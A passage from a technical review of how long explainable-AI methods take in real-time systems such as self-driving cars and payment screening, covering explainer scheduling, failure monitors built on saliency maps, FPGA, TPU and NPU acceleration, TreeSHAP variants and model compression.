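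These are averages over 100 runs, so they don't show tail latencies. Five steps are few for integrated gradients, which usually needs 20 to 300. If the time grew in proportion to the number of steps, 20 steps would bring the total to more than 16 ms.

Basaran and Dressler judged faithfulness by testing how well a simple linear model built from the scores reproduced the LSTM's behaviour near each input. Integrated gradients did best, but the paper is inconsistent about the other two methods. It describes attention as the least faithful. But in the direct comparison, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, integrated gradients scored 0.41 higher than SHAP and only 0.17 higher than attention, which would make SHAP the least faithful.

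In a car, an in-line explanation delays braking even when it meets the deadline. At 30 m/s, every 10 ms of explaining adds 30 cm to the distance the car covers before it starts to brake.

An in-line system also needs a rule for late explanations. *FALCON* (Que, Liu and Yao, 2026) describes a similar safeguard for a perception system that maps the free and occupied space around a car. When a new map is late, a watchdog program shifts the previous one to allow for the car's movement, flags it as stale and publishes it. In three runs of 100,000 frames, every frame had an output no more than 10.2 ms after its 100 ms deadline. These runs used a lighter stand-in workload because the full network took about 1.3 seconds per frame. The method's weakness is that the old map omits a pedestrian who first appears in the late frame.

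An old explanation is a worse substitute than an old map because it explains a different decision. If the explanation isn't ready by the deadline, the system can let the action through unexplained, but then the check misses exactly the slow frames. The system can also block the action, which is dangerous if the action was to brake.

### In parallel: the explanation follows

Suppose a camera delivers a frame every 100 ms and the explainer takes 540 ms per frame, the time G-CAME took per image in the *ODExAI* tests. The explainer starts on a new frame at 0 ms, finishes at 540 ms and starts again on the frame that arrives at 600 ms, so it explains one frame in six. A car at 30 m/s travels 16 m before the first heatmap is ready, and five newer frames arrive in that time. The second heatmap is ready at 1,140 ms. Until then the first is the latest available, and by then the car is 34 m past the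 point where the camera took the first frame.

Putting the skipped frames in a queue makes matters worse. Ten frames arrive each second and the explainer completes fewer than two, so the queue grows by about eight frames a second for as long as the car drives. A frame that arrives $t$ seconds into the journey gets its explanation after a delay of

$$\left(\frac{T_{\text{xai}}}{T_{\text{frame}}} - 1\right)t$$

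where $T_{\text{frame}}$ is the time between frames. Here the delay is $4.4t$. After one minute, 489 frames are waiting or in progress, which as uncompressed full-HD images would fill about 3 GB of memory, and the newest will get its heatmap 264 seconds later. Six explainers working in turn could keep up with the camera, but each heatmap would still be 540 ms late.

A system that explains every sixth frame may also have no heatmap for the frame an engineer wants to examine. If the engineer wants to know why the planner switched from cruising to braking, the frame that caused the switch has only a one in six chance of having a heatmap.

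Running the explainer after the decision removes the time pressure but doesn't reduce the computation. An hour of driving produces 36,000 frames, which the same explainer could process overnight in 5.4 hours. D-RISE, at 99 seconds per image, would need 41 days. The uncompressed frames from one camera would take up 224 GB. Even a deferred system may therefore have to choose which frames to explain, and perhaps which to keep as evidence in case of a crash.

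### How a parallel explainer can delay the decision

A parallel explainer often runs on the same computer as the model. It may delay the model by competing for the processor or for access to memory, even though the action does not wait for the explanation.

Que and colleagues measured this effect by running an ordinary image network and a second, unrelated program on the same GPU. On an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, the slowest run took 1.07 times the median when the network ran alone and 2.13 times the median with the second program. Each ratio uses the median of its own test, so it leaves out any slowdown that affected all frames equally. The second program multiplied matrices and did not compute explanations, but an explainer's extra passes also consist largely of matrix multiplication, so they might cause similar delays.

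In another test, Que and colleagues set each deadline 10% above the platform's median. A GPU running a second workload missed 4.5% of its deadlines. At ten frames a second, that would be about one miss every two seconds.

An explainer that runs on a different processor can still cause delays if it shares memory with the decision system. On the FPGA board in *FALCON*, one stage of the perception system took a median of 52.5 ms and 54.3 ms at worst. When other processor cores kept the shared memory busy, the median rose to 65.1 ms and the worst case to 88.7 ms. The stage did the same number of calculations, but its data arrived more slowly.

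Other work on this board's processor cores raised the model's slowest run to 1.78 times the median. Giving the model's program real-time priority increased that ratio to more than 3.5, while reserving whole cores for the program reduced it to 1.08. Some GPUs' run times also vary widely without competing work. An otherwise idle RTX 4090 took up to 2.75 times its median, so the explainer is not necessarily the cause of a late frame.

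An engineer could instead run the explainer only when there is time to spare. Pei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SlackDrive*, do something similar with a driving model that can run at several levels of effort. Their controller tracks how slowly recent steps ran compared with normal, as an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. Before the next step, it picks the best setting whose normal latency $L_0$ satisfies

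$$L_0(\mu + \kappa\sigma) \le \tau_{\max}$$

where $\tau_{\max}$ is the time limit and $\kappa$ sets the safety margin. The same rule could cover a planner and an explainer together. With a limit of 100 ms, steps running 20% slower than normal, a spread of 0.1 and $\kappa = 2$, the normal latencies may add up to 71 ms. A planner that normally takes 33 ms would leave 38 ms for an explanation.

On a driving benchmark where a late plan scores zero, the controller raised the score from 63.0 to 76.7 under a 130 ms limit. But it relies on delays that persist from one step to the next, and it did worse than the best fixed setting when load spikes came at random.

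### Explaining only some decisions

Another way to save time is to explain only the decisions that look uncertain or unusual. In the fraud detector that Ismail and Karaarslan propose, a network learns to compress and rebuild legitimate payments, so it rebuilds unfamiliar ones badly. If the error is below a threshold, the system approves the payment without an explanation. Otherwise, SHAP runs and a person reviews the case. Ismail and Karaarslan expect under 1% of payments to exceed the threshold, but they present a design and do not report measured times.

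The time saved by using a smaller background sample depends heavily on the model. Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) timed explanations of card payments with 24 features in *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*. With a background sample of 600 other payments, one SHAP explanation took 6 seconds for a neural network and 120 seconds for gradient-boosted trees. With a sample of 4,000, it took 34 and 242 seconds. LIME took about 4 to 5 seconds whatever the model, but its results often disagreed with the model's own predictions because the data had many categories, such as card types.

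A bank that handles a million payments a day and explains 1% of them must produce 10,000 explanations a day. At 6 seconds each, one machine could finish in about 17 hours. At 120 seconds each, the bank would need 14 machines. Alarms also arrive unevenly. A burst of fraud, or snowfall in the case of a car, can make many inputs look unusual at once, so the queue may build up when delays do the most harm.

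The larger drawback is that the trigger misses the cases an investigator would most want to understand. A fraud that resembles an ordinary payment produces a small error, so the system approves it without an explanation. In a car, the equivalent is a mistake the system makes with high confidence. Explaining a random sample of ordinary decisions would catch a few of these cases and also show what a normal explanation looks like.

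Ismail and Karaarslan's algorithm applies SHAP to the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the payment. But the alarm depends on the rebuilt payment, which both halves help produce. Scores for the encoder alone would therefore not be a fully faithful explanation of why the system stopped the payment.

### Reusing explanations and moving the work elsewhere

Successive camera frames resemble one another, so an explainer might reuse an earlier explanation. Roy and Singh (2026), in *Scalable Explainability-as-a-Service (XaaS) for Edge AI Systems*, set four conditions for reuse. The new input must be similar to the old one, the model must give the same prediction for both, the explanation must come from the current model version or pass a new check, and it must be faithful enough for the new input. The check alters the input 15 times and compares the model's responses with those the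 stored explanation implies. It caught 95.5% of the explanations that were no longer valid.

In a test with 80 vehicles, nearby servers stored explanations and computed new ones when necessary. The system could reuse an explanation for 68.5% of requests, and the average latency was 48 ms. Reused explanations probably arrived much faster than new ones. Roy and Singh put the time for a lookup on a nearby server at 5 to 10 ms. If every reused explanation had arrived that quickly, the new ones, which unfamiliar scenes require, would have taken 130 to 140 ms on average.

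Reuse also assumes that similar inputs with the same prediction have the same explanation. But a car may brake in two nearly identical street scenes, once for a pedestrian and once for a red light. If a pedestrian has moved, an old heatmap marks the wrong place. The four conditions reduce the risk of such errors, but reuse still provides an explanation that was good enough for a similar decision rather than an explanation of the current one.

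Moving the explainer to a separate machine frees the car's processor and memory for the model, but the system then has to send the input over a network. An uncompressed full-HD frame would take half a second at 100 megabits per second. Compression shortens that, but it can alter pixels, so the explainer may work on a slightly different image from the one the model saw. The remote machine also needs the same version of the model, and decisions made without a connection go unexplained unless the car saves the inputs. Roy and Singh say such delays are acceptable for explanations meant for people but probably too long for control loops.

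### When drivers and passengers can use an explanation

Whether half a second is too long depends on what the person has to do. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) sorts explanations by urgency. It allows milliseconds for a sudden obstacle, seconds for what the car has detected, seconds to minutes for route choices, and up to years for an analysis after the trip.

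The first category is hard to justify for human readers. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and Pitts in which drivers had to resume control from the car. Drivers reacted faster with four seconds' notice than with seven, but they took over less well. If even four seconds is short, a person gains little from receiving a heatmap in 5 ms instead of 500. An explainer that needs 540 ms uses 14% of a four-second warning and 8% of a seven-second one, so requesting the takeover early matters more than explaining it quickly.

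An explanation before the manoeuvre is most valuable when it exposes a mistake that the person can still correct. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a test by the security company McAfee in which a sticker on a 35 mph sign made a Tesla read it as 85 mph and accelerate. They suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" would have given a passenger a reason to press a stop button. This use is plausible, but they do not test it. A short text showing the detected limit would be enough here, without any attribution.

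In a study that the same paper summarises, Kim and colleagues showed passengers explanations on the windscreen, both in a laboratory and on real roads. Explanations that adapted to the level of risk worked better when passengers would otherwise have had too much to take in. They also increased trust and the feeling of safety, though a passenger can feel safe for bad reasons. As Atakishiyev and colleagues describe them, neither this study nor the takeover experiment compares the same explanation before and after a manoeuvre. The evidence therefore supports giving drivers several seconds to take over, but it does not settle when a passenger benefits most from an explanation of a lane change.

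*Saliency-Based Attention Shifting* (2025) proposes guiding a driver's eyes before a takeover. The system would highlight the parts of the scene that matter for a hazard the car cannot identify. Its maps show where a person should look, which may differ from what influenced the car's model, so they are not strictly attributions.

### Monitors that turn attribution maps into warnings

A program can react much faster than a driver, and researchers have tried to build monitors that detect trouble from attribution maps. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) trained a second network to predict the error of a steering network. The second network predicted the error better from maps of the influential pixels than from the camera images.

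*ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea into a warning system that needs no examples of failure. For each camera image, the system makes 20 copies with random noise added, computes the gradient of the steering angle for each, and averages the results into a heatmap. It then reduces the heatmap to a single number. One version uses the map's average brightness, another uses the average change since the last map, and a third measures how poorly a network trained on normal maps reconstructs the new one. The system issues a warning if the highest number in a window of about a second exceeds a threshold that only 5% of windows should reach in normal driving.

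In a simulator, Stocco and colleagues tested the system on 349 failures, in which the car left the road because of bad weather, darkness or deliberate faults in the steering network. The version based on change predicted 98% of them three seconds ahead, enough time to avoid them at the simulator's 30 mph. But only 44% of its warnings were correct. With a false alarm rate of 5% per window, it would also raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds of normal driving.

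The success of this version is weak evidence for the value of the explanation itself. As printed in the paper, the formula averages the change over all pixels, which equals the change in the map's average brightness. If the bright area moved from the road to the sky and kept the same brightness, the result would stay the same. The monitor would react to how strongly the output depends on the pixels overall, but would not use the location of the bright areas, which makes a heatmap informative to people.

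*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared the system with a simpler signal of danger, which was disagreement between several copies of the steering network trained from different random starting points. Two of the three authors had also worked on *ThirdEye*. The table shows averages for warnings one to three seconds before 265 failures in the same simulator. SelfOracle is an older monitor that looks for unfamiliar camera images.

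| Monitor | Failures predicted | Correct warnings | Combined score | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye | 88% | 24% | 66 | At least 260 ms |
| SelfOracle | 79% | 60% | 75 | 12.8 ms |
| 5 networks | 94% | 78% | 90 | 2.5 ms |
| 50 networks | 94% | 96% | 94 | 17.7 ms |

The combined score gives most weight to predicting failures. ThirdEye scored 85 in its original test, and the drop to 66 shows how much such results depend on the set-up, including the length of the windows. Grewal and colleagues report ThirdEye's time only as 105 times slower than the ensembles, so the 260 ms figure assumes that they meant the smallest ensemble. All times are for a CPU.

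Much of that gap is probably due to software. Twenty forward and twenty backward passes are only eight times as many as the small ensemble's five forward passes. A better implementation might therefore meet a 100 ms deadline, but it would still give more false alarms. The comparison is imperfect because the ensembles used newly trained steering networks, but the difference in accuracy is large.

Later monitors for driving systems also do well without attribution maps. *EvoEye* (2026) predicts collisions from signals that pass between the parts of a complete driving system, such as perception and planning, and takes 6.26 ms on a CPU. In two simulated scenarios, with false alarms limited to 5% of frames, it detected 15 to 24 percentage points more of the dangerous cases than the best alternative. Work on attention-based monitors continues, for example in *OGAM* (2026), which concerns models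 that turn images and instructions directly into actions.

Advani (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a monitor needs to look inside the model. Advani measured the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. For a driving planner, a monitor that read the network's internal values reached 0.868, while one that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path reached 0.924. For a network that draws road maps, the figures were 0.780 and 0.825. Advani did not test attribution maps, but they should be compared in the same way, since computing a heatmap for every frame takes extra time and is only worthwhile if it gives better warnings than the planned path already provides.

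## Hardware that speeds up explanations

A faster chip can finish each pass of an explainer sooner or run several passes side by side, but the method still needs the same number of passes. If a method needs $N$ passes and the chip completes $B$ of them together in time $t_B$, one explanation takes about

$$T_{\text{xai}} \approx \left\lceil \frac{N}{B} \right\rceil t_B$$

where the brackets round up to a whole number of batches. With 512 masks, batches of 64 and 10 ms per batch, the explanation takes 80 ms. A chip twice as fast would take 40 ms, and it would still run the model 512 times.

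Batching the masks for a single decision shortens the wait because they are all available at the start, but batching different decisions can lengthen it. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) note in their survey, *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, that large batches usually raise throughput but can increase latency. If a camera delivers ten frames a second, the first frame in a batch of ten waits 0.9 seconds for the last one to arrive.

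Less of Grad-CAM's work can overlap, because its backward pass starts from the model's output and cannot begin until the forward pass has finished. The only way to get a single heatmap sooner is to speed up one of the two passes.

### Running a network backwards on an FPGA

*Gradient Backpropagation based Feature Attribution to Enable Explainable-AI on the Edge* (Bhat, Assoa and Raychowdhury, 2022) describes an FPGA circuit that runs the forward and backward passes on the same arithmetic units. The circuit carries the gradient back to the pixels, whereas the same group's later compile-time Grad-CAM stops at the last feature maps.

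The design depends on a property of convolution that a one-dimensional case shows. A filter with three weights computes

$$y_i = w_0x_i + w_1x_{i+1} + w_2x_{i+2}$$

The input value $x_n$ therefore affects $y_n$ through $w_0$, $y_{n-1}$ through $w_1$ and $y_{n-2}$ through $w_2$. If $g^y$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to each output $y$, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$g^x_n = w_2g^y_{n-2} + w_1g^y_{n-1} + w_0g^y_n$$

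The gradient passes back through a convolutional layer by another convolution, with the weights in reverse order. For an image, this means rotating the filter by 180 degrees. The input and output channels also swap, so weights that led from input channel 3 to output channel 5 now carry the gradient from 5 to 3. The circuit only has to read the weights from memory in a different order. For fully connected layers, it reads the weight matrix in transposed order.

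The other layers need a little information from the forward pass. A ReLU lets the gradient through where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere, so one bit per value is enough. Max-pooling keeps the largest of four neighbouring values, and two bits record which one it was. Ordinary automatic differentiation software stores the activations instead of these bits.

On the test network, this reduced the stored data from 3.4 megabits to 24.7 kilobits, a factor of 137. The two pooling layers account for 24,576 of those bits and a single ReLU for the other 128. Adding a ReLU after every convolution, as many networks do, would raise the total to about 123 kilobits, still 28 times less than the software needs. The 3.4 megabits are for 32-bit activations, while the FPGA uses 16-bit numbers, so part of the saving comes from the difference in precision.

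The circuit supports three attribution methods, which differ in how they pass gradients back through a ReLU. A saliency map is the plain gradient, computed using a stored mask of which units the image activated. DeconvNet removes negative gradients instead of using the mask. This saves memory but makes the explanation less faithful, because DeconvNet treats a ReLU the same way whether or not the image activated it. Guided backpropagation uses the mask and also removes negative gradients. Removing negative gradients discards evidence against the class, so the heatmaps from DeconvNet and guided backpropagation are not true gradients of the output.

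Bhat and colleagues fitted the design to three boards:

| Board | Decision only | Decision and explanation | Added latency | Logic cells in use with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pynq-Z2 | 43.53 ms | 66.75 ms | 53% | 99% |
| Ultra96-V2 | 24.56 ms | 39.96 ms | 63% | 89% |
| ZCU104 | 15.32 ms | 26.37 ms | 72% | 37% |

The paper reports added latency of 50% to 72%, after rounding. The number of multipliers barely changes, but the control logic grows, leaving almost no room for anything else on the smallest board. On a larger board, separate circuits could run the backward pass for one image during the forward pass for the next. That would raise throughput about 1.6 times without making each explanation arrive sooner.

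These latencies come from a simulation with a 100 MHz clock. The network is also small. It sorts 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images into ten classes with 88% accuracy, using about 25 million multiply-adds per forward pass. ResNet-18 uses about 72 times as many on a full-sized image. At the same rate, the ZCU104 would need about 1.1 seconds for ResNet-18's decision alone and 1.9 seconds for the decision and explanation together.

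Better-optimised designs can run driving networks on this board. *Real-Time Semantic Segmentation on FPGA for Autonomous Vehicles Using LMIINet* (2025) reports that a network that labels every pixel of a street scene runs in 50.1 ms without generating explanations. If a backward pass also added 72% here, the total would be 86 ms, leaving 14 ms of a 100 ms frame for planning and everything else.

### Explanations as matrix operations

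Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip for multiplying large matrices. Its core is a grid of 256 by 256 cells that can complete 65,536 multiplications of 8-bit numbers in each clock cycle. Pan and Mishra (2023), in *Hardware Acceleration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, rewrote three explanation methods as matrix operations to suit it. They tested VGG19 on small photographs and ResNet50 on traces of malware, with these times for ten inputs:

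| Method | Network | CPU | GPU | TPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model distillation | VGG19 | 550.7 s | 29 s | 15.2 s |
| Model distillation | ResNet50 | 1,456.1 s | 176 s | 36.8 s |
| Shapley values | VGG19 | 580.2 s | 77.1 s | 18.3 s |
| Shapley values | ResNet50 | 50.1 s | 11.6 s | 3.8 s |
| Integrated gradients | VGG19 | 443.1 s | 17.2 s | 4.5 s |
| Integrated gradients | ResNet50 | 17.3 s | 1.6 s | 0.8 s |

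The TPU was 1.9 to 4.8 times as fast as the GPU. The paper's headline figures, 39 times the speed of the CPU and 4 times that of the GPU, are averages for distillation. Some of its other speedups do not match its reported times. For integrated gradients on VGG19, the paper gives a speedup of 25.7 times over the CPU, but the reported times imply 98. The paper also compares a cloud service with 128 TPU cores to a single consumer graphics card, so the results do not show that a TPU of similar size and power would be faster than the GPU.

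Integrated gradients on ResNet50 took an average of 0.08 seconds per input over ten inputs. If the TPU processes all ten together, the first result may not be ready for 0.8 seconds, or eight 100 ms frames, even though the average is shorter than one frame.

Explanation methods written in matrix form still need values computed from the model. For integrated gradients, Pan and Mishra average the values at neighbouring points on the path and fit a polynomial, but the network still has to compute those values. For Shapley values, they represent the model's outputs as a vector with one entry for every subset of features. The payment model with 29 features would need 537 million entries, about 2 GB at four bytes each, all of which would have to be computed first.

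#### Can one convolution stand in for a network?

Distillation in general means training a simple model to imitate a complicated one. Here the simple model is a single convolution with an unknown kernel $K$, so that the input $X$ and output $Y$ satisfy $X * K = Y$. A Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies, turns convolution into ordinary multiplication, so the kernel follows from a division:

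$$K = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{F}(Y)}{\mathcal{F}(X)}\right)$$

The method scores a part of the input by setting that part to zero, which gives $X'$, and measuring the change $Y - X' * K$.

The calculation is fast, but it does not test whether a convolution describes the network. Unless some frequency is missing from the input, the division finds a kernel that fits a single pair of $X$ and $Y$ exactly, even if $Y$ is random. For example, a network that turns $(x_0, x_1)$ into $(5x_0, 4x_0)$ ignores $x_1$, and it outputs $(5, 4)$ for the input $(1, 2)$. The kernel $(1, 2)$ reproduces this output exactly if the convolution wraps around, as the Fourier method assumes. Removing $x_0$ from the fitted model changes the output by $(1, 2)$, and removing $x_1$ changes it by $(4, 2)$, so the method attributes more of the output to $x_1$, which the network ignored.

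The mistake arises because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere. Since it is also linear, the score $Y - X' * K$ is the removed part convolved with $K$. Two identical patches in different places therefore get equally strong scores, and a patch whose pixels are all zero gets a score of zero. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function close to one image, but its weights vary across the image because different units are active in different places. Fitting one kernel to many altered copies of the image would at least show how large the error is. Pan and Mishra report speed, energy use and example explanations, but no measure of faithfulness.

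### Approximate multipliers

An approximate multiplier saves power by leaving out some of the circuitry for the least significant digits, which makes its products slightly wrong. *ApproXAI* (2025) presents XAIedge, a framework that uses approximate arithmetic for the same three methods, and claims twice the energy efficiency of exact hardware with comparable accuracy.

The evidence for this is weak. The power figures come from circuit synthesis and estimates, and the paper shows no gain in speed, so an explanation that missed its deadline would still miss it. The paper criticises earlier work for overlooking Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip for small devices, but its own experiments ran on a cloud TPU. The correlations it plots are close to zero, so they do not support the claim of comparable accuracy or show how much the approximation reduced accuracy.

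If only the explainer uses approximate multipliers, the decision stays the same, but the explainer runs a slightly different network from the one that produced the decision. With integrated gradients, users could detect some of the resulting errors by checking whether the scores still add up to the change in the exact model's output between the baseline and the actual input. This check would miss errors that cancel out in the sum.

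### Tree models in finance

Banks and trading firms often use gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. For these models, a better algorithm can remove most of the computation without special hardware. TreeShap computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees, without running the model on thousands of masked inputs.

When a feature is missing, the usual version of TreeShap follows both branches of a split and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. Each leaf then contributes separately. Let $R$ be the leaf's value multiplied by the share of training data that reaches it. Revealing feature $j$ multiplies $R$ by a factor $q_j$, which is zero if the input fails the test on the way to the leaf and otherwise one divided by the share of data that passes. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, write the leaf's contribution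 to the score of feature $i$ as an integral:

$$\phi_i = R\,(q_i - 1)\int_0^1 \prod_{j \neq i}\big(1 - p + p\,q_j\big)\,dp$$

The product covers the other features on the path, and $p$ is the probability that each of them is present. Eight points are enough to compute the integral to the limit of 32-bit precision.

Suppose a tree outputs 1, flagging a payment, only if the payment is foreign and made at night. Half of the training payments are foreign, half are made at night, and 40% are both. If the tree tests for foreign payments first, half of the payments pass, and 80% of those are made at night. Then $R = 0.4$, and the factors are 2 for "foreign" and 1.25 for "night". The formula gives 0.45 to "foreign" and 0.15 to "night".

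If the tree tests for night first, the two scores swap, even though the tree flags the same payments. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that this version can explain equivalent trees differently. Filling in missing features from a background sample avoids the problem but can take much longer. Even when a TreeShap result is exact and fast, a compliance officer may therefore learn more from it about the order of the tests than about the decision rule.

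#### TreeShap on a GPU

Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020), in *GPUTreeShap*, adapted TreeShap to GPUs. GPUs run threads in groups of 32 that must all execute the same instruction, and ordinary TreeShap branches too much for this. Their program first splits every tree into separate paths from root to leaf. It then merges repeated tests of the same feature into one range, such as an amount between 100 and 500 euros, and packs the paths into groups of threads, leaving as few threads idle as possible. It does this packing once per model and reuses the result for every later explanation.

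With 10,000 inputs, one V100 GPU was 13 to 19 times as fast as 40 CPU cores on medium and large models. Small models ran little or no faster on the GPU, because starting it took as long as the calculation. For a model with 100 trees, the CPU was faster for batches of fewer than about 180 inputs.

Eight GPUs generated explanations for 1.2 million inputs a second with this model, and the 40 CPU cores generated them for 7,000. A bank that handles a million payments a day could explain them all in under a second on the GPUs, but it may not need GPUs, since the CPU cores would finish in less than two and a half minutes.

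In later tests by Wettenstein and colleagues, the newer integral method on a CPU was faster than the older method on a V100 GPU for each of the four largest models. For one of these models, which had 1,000 trees, explaining 1,000 inputs took 7.8 seconds with the older method on the CPU, 1.6 seconds with the older method on the GPU and 1.3 seconds with the integral method on the CPU. XGBoost, a widely used library for boosted trees, has adopted the integral method.

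#### Explaining one order at a time

A trading system receives one market update at a time, so the latency for a single input matters more than these batch results. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports times for complete calls on an RTX A6000 GPU, with one input and a single tree of 256 leaves. Its own program took 0.41 ms, XGBoost's new method 1.33 ms and the older GPU program 2.41 ms. The paper attributes much of the gap to preparation, because the two slower programs rebuild their representation of the tree and send it to the GPU at every call.

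Even 0.41 ms is about 200 times as long as the fastest audited trading system takes to make a forecast with its smallest LSTM. A CPU can be quicker for small models. In separate tests, Mohammadi and colleagues measured 0.03 ms per input on a CPU for a forest with 100 leaves in total and 0.29 ms for one with 1,000. *TT-FSI* (2026) found a similar pattern for scores that describe how features act together. With 12 features, one routine took 2.2 ms on a CPU and 24.5 ms on a GPU.

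Payment screening allows far more time. Mohammadi and colleagues took 41.5 ms per input to explain a forest with 100,000 leaves on a CPU, while ordinary TreeShap took 169 ms. Both fit within the 200 ms budget for instant payments if the rest of the system is fast, but only the faster method meets the 50 ms target for card fraud.

Very deep trees can also make the older methods inaccurate, because rounding errors grow with depth. On forests up to 100 levels deep, the sum of ordinary TreeShap's scores differed from the correct total by around a billion. Boosted trees rarely have more than 16 levels, according to Mitchell and colleagues, so this error should not affect most financial models.

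### Why chips built for forward passes struggle with gradients

Small devices often contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that runs forward passes quickly on little power. *Performance Comparison of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Implementation on Two Edge Devices* tests how well such a chip runs Grad-CAM. At the University of Niš, Ćojbašić, Despenić and colleagues trained YOLOv8n, a small object detector, to recognise emergency vehicles. They tested it on a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-8L, an NPU rated at 13 trillion operations a second, and on an NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano, whose GPU is rated at up to 40 trillion.

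The Hailo was typically faster than the Jetson at detecting vehicles, but the Jetson was faster when the devices also had to produce Grad-CAM heatmaps. Ćojbašić and colleagues attribute this to split processing on the Raspberry Pi, where the Hailo NPU cannot run the whole pipeline. The Jetson's GPU can run both the detector and the gradient calculation.

The paper reports only relative speeds, averaged over several batch sizes, so it does not show whether either device would meet a 100 ms deadline. The images were stored photographs resized to 256 by 256 pixels. The heatmaps looked clear on both devices, but nobody measured their faithfulness.

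An NPU handles only the forward operations, like the inference engines that run many deployed models. It also usually rounds the network's numbers to 8-bit integers. Rounding turns a smooth function into a series of flat steps, where the gradient is zero. A gradient-based explainer therefore needs a second copy of the network with unrounded numbers, which usually runs on the CPU.

Moving work between chips adds delay even without gradients. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026) puts the time to transfer high-resolution features between a CPU and an NPU at 4 to 15 ms. In *Leveraging Simultaneous Usage of Edge GPU Hardware Engines for Video Face Detection* (2025), a face-recognition network took about 50 ms longer per frame on a Jetson's dedicated inference engine than on its GPU. The engine did not support 63 of the network's layers, so those layers ran on the GPU. Google's Edge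 TPU is more restrictive because its compiler can divide a network between the Edge TPU and the CPU only once, according to *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The CPU runs everything from the first unsupported operation onward, including any later layers the Edge TPU could run.

The FPGA design suggests a way around this. Since the backward pass of a convolution is another convolution, an engineer could add the reversed layers to the end of the network and compile the whole as one long forward pass. The ReLU masks only require element-wise multiplication, which all ten edge chips in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* can do. The compilers might not accept the complete graph, though, and 8-bit rounding might erase small gradients.

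Class activation mapping avoids the problem in networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (2026) compares several variants that share one forward pass. Reducing the heatmap to an on-off mask added at most 0.012 ms to a total of 43 to 45 ms per batch. YOLOv8n does not end in these layers, so the Niš detector could not use class activation mapping directly.

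Occlusion and other sampling methods also need only forward passes, so an NPU can run them at full speed, but they may take hundreds or thousands of passes.

### No road or market tests

No one appears to have published a test of an explanation accelerator in a moving vehicle or a live trading system. The trading benchmarks measure time only until the forecast appears, and Ćojbašić and colleagues leave live camera images to future work. Latencies on the road could be quite different, because the accelerator would share memory with the car's other software, and competing memory traffic slowed the FPGA board in Que and colleagues' tests.

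## Compressed models and their explanations

Engineers can also speed up a decision by compressing the model. Each pass through a compressed model takes less time, so explanations should be faster to compute too. But the compressed model is a new network. It may give the same answers as the original while relying on different features of the input, and the software that runs it may not support the methods that produced the original's heatmaps.

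### Three ways to shrink a network

Quantization stores and computes a network in low-precision numbers. Trained weights are usually 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32), and the most common replacement is the 8-bit integer (INT8). NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*, part of the documentation for the inference engine TensorRT, describes a scheme that divides each number by a scale $s$, rounds the result and limits it to the available range. Multiplying by the scale again gives an approximation of the original weight $w$:

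$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{clip}\big(\mathrm{round}(w/s),\,-127,\,127\big)$$

According to PyTorch's *Introduction to Quantization*, using 8-bit integers (INT8) makes a model four times smaller, and hardware typically computes two to four times faster with them. Engineers can round a finished network (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training). In *Optimization of Real-Time Object Detection on Edge Devices*, Jabbar, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on five small detectors. Post-training quantization cut latency by up to a factor of three, but it lowered the accuracy score of one detector, YOLOv5s, from 46.2 to 43.0 out of 100. Quantization-aware training brought the score back to 45.3.

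Pruning removes the weights that seem to matter least, often just the smallest. Structured pruning takes out whole filters or channels, leaving smaller matrices that run faster on any chip. Unstructured pruning sets scattered individual weights to zero. An ordinary GPU still multiplies by those zeros, so unstructured pruning needs specialised hardware to save time, as Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues note in *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*.

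Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The student can have far fewer channels or layers, so it runs quickly on ordinary hardware. Standard distillation compares only the two networks' outputs, so the student can produce the same outputs as the teacher while relying on different parts of the image.

Compressing a network, like using a faster chip, shortens each pass but leaves the number of passes the same. If a pass drops from 12 ms to 4 ms, running 500 masks one after another takes 2 seconds instead of 6, provided the explainer runs on the compressed network.

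### Explaining a network that did not decide

Gradient methods often cannot run on the compressed network. They cannot run on the Hailo chip, for example, and PyTorch supports only the forward pass for quantized operations. When gradient methods cannot run, teams compute the heatmap on the original full-precision network.

Running gradient explanations on the original model instead of the compressed one removes the gain in speed. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) converted a small medical-image classifier to INT8 but ran the gradient methods on the PyTorch version. With four processor threads, a decision took 2.5 ms in INT8 and 5.9 ms in PyTorch. Some of that difference comes from the change of software, but a gradient explainer would have to run at the slower speed either way.

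A heatmap computed from the original network may also explain a decision that the system didn't act on. Suppose the quantized network in a car misclassifies a stop sign that the original classifies correctly. The heatmap then shows how the original recognised the sign, so an engineer can't use it to find the cause of the mistake.

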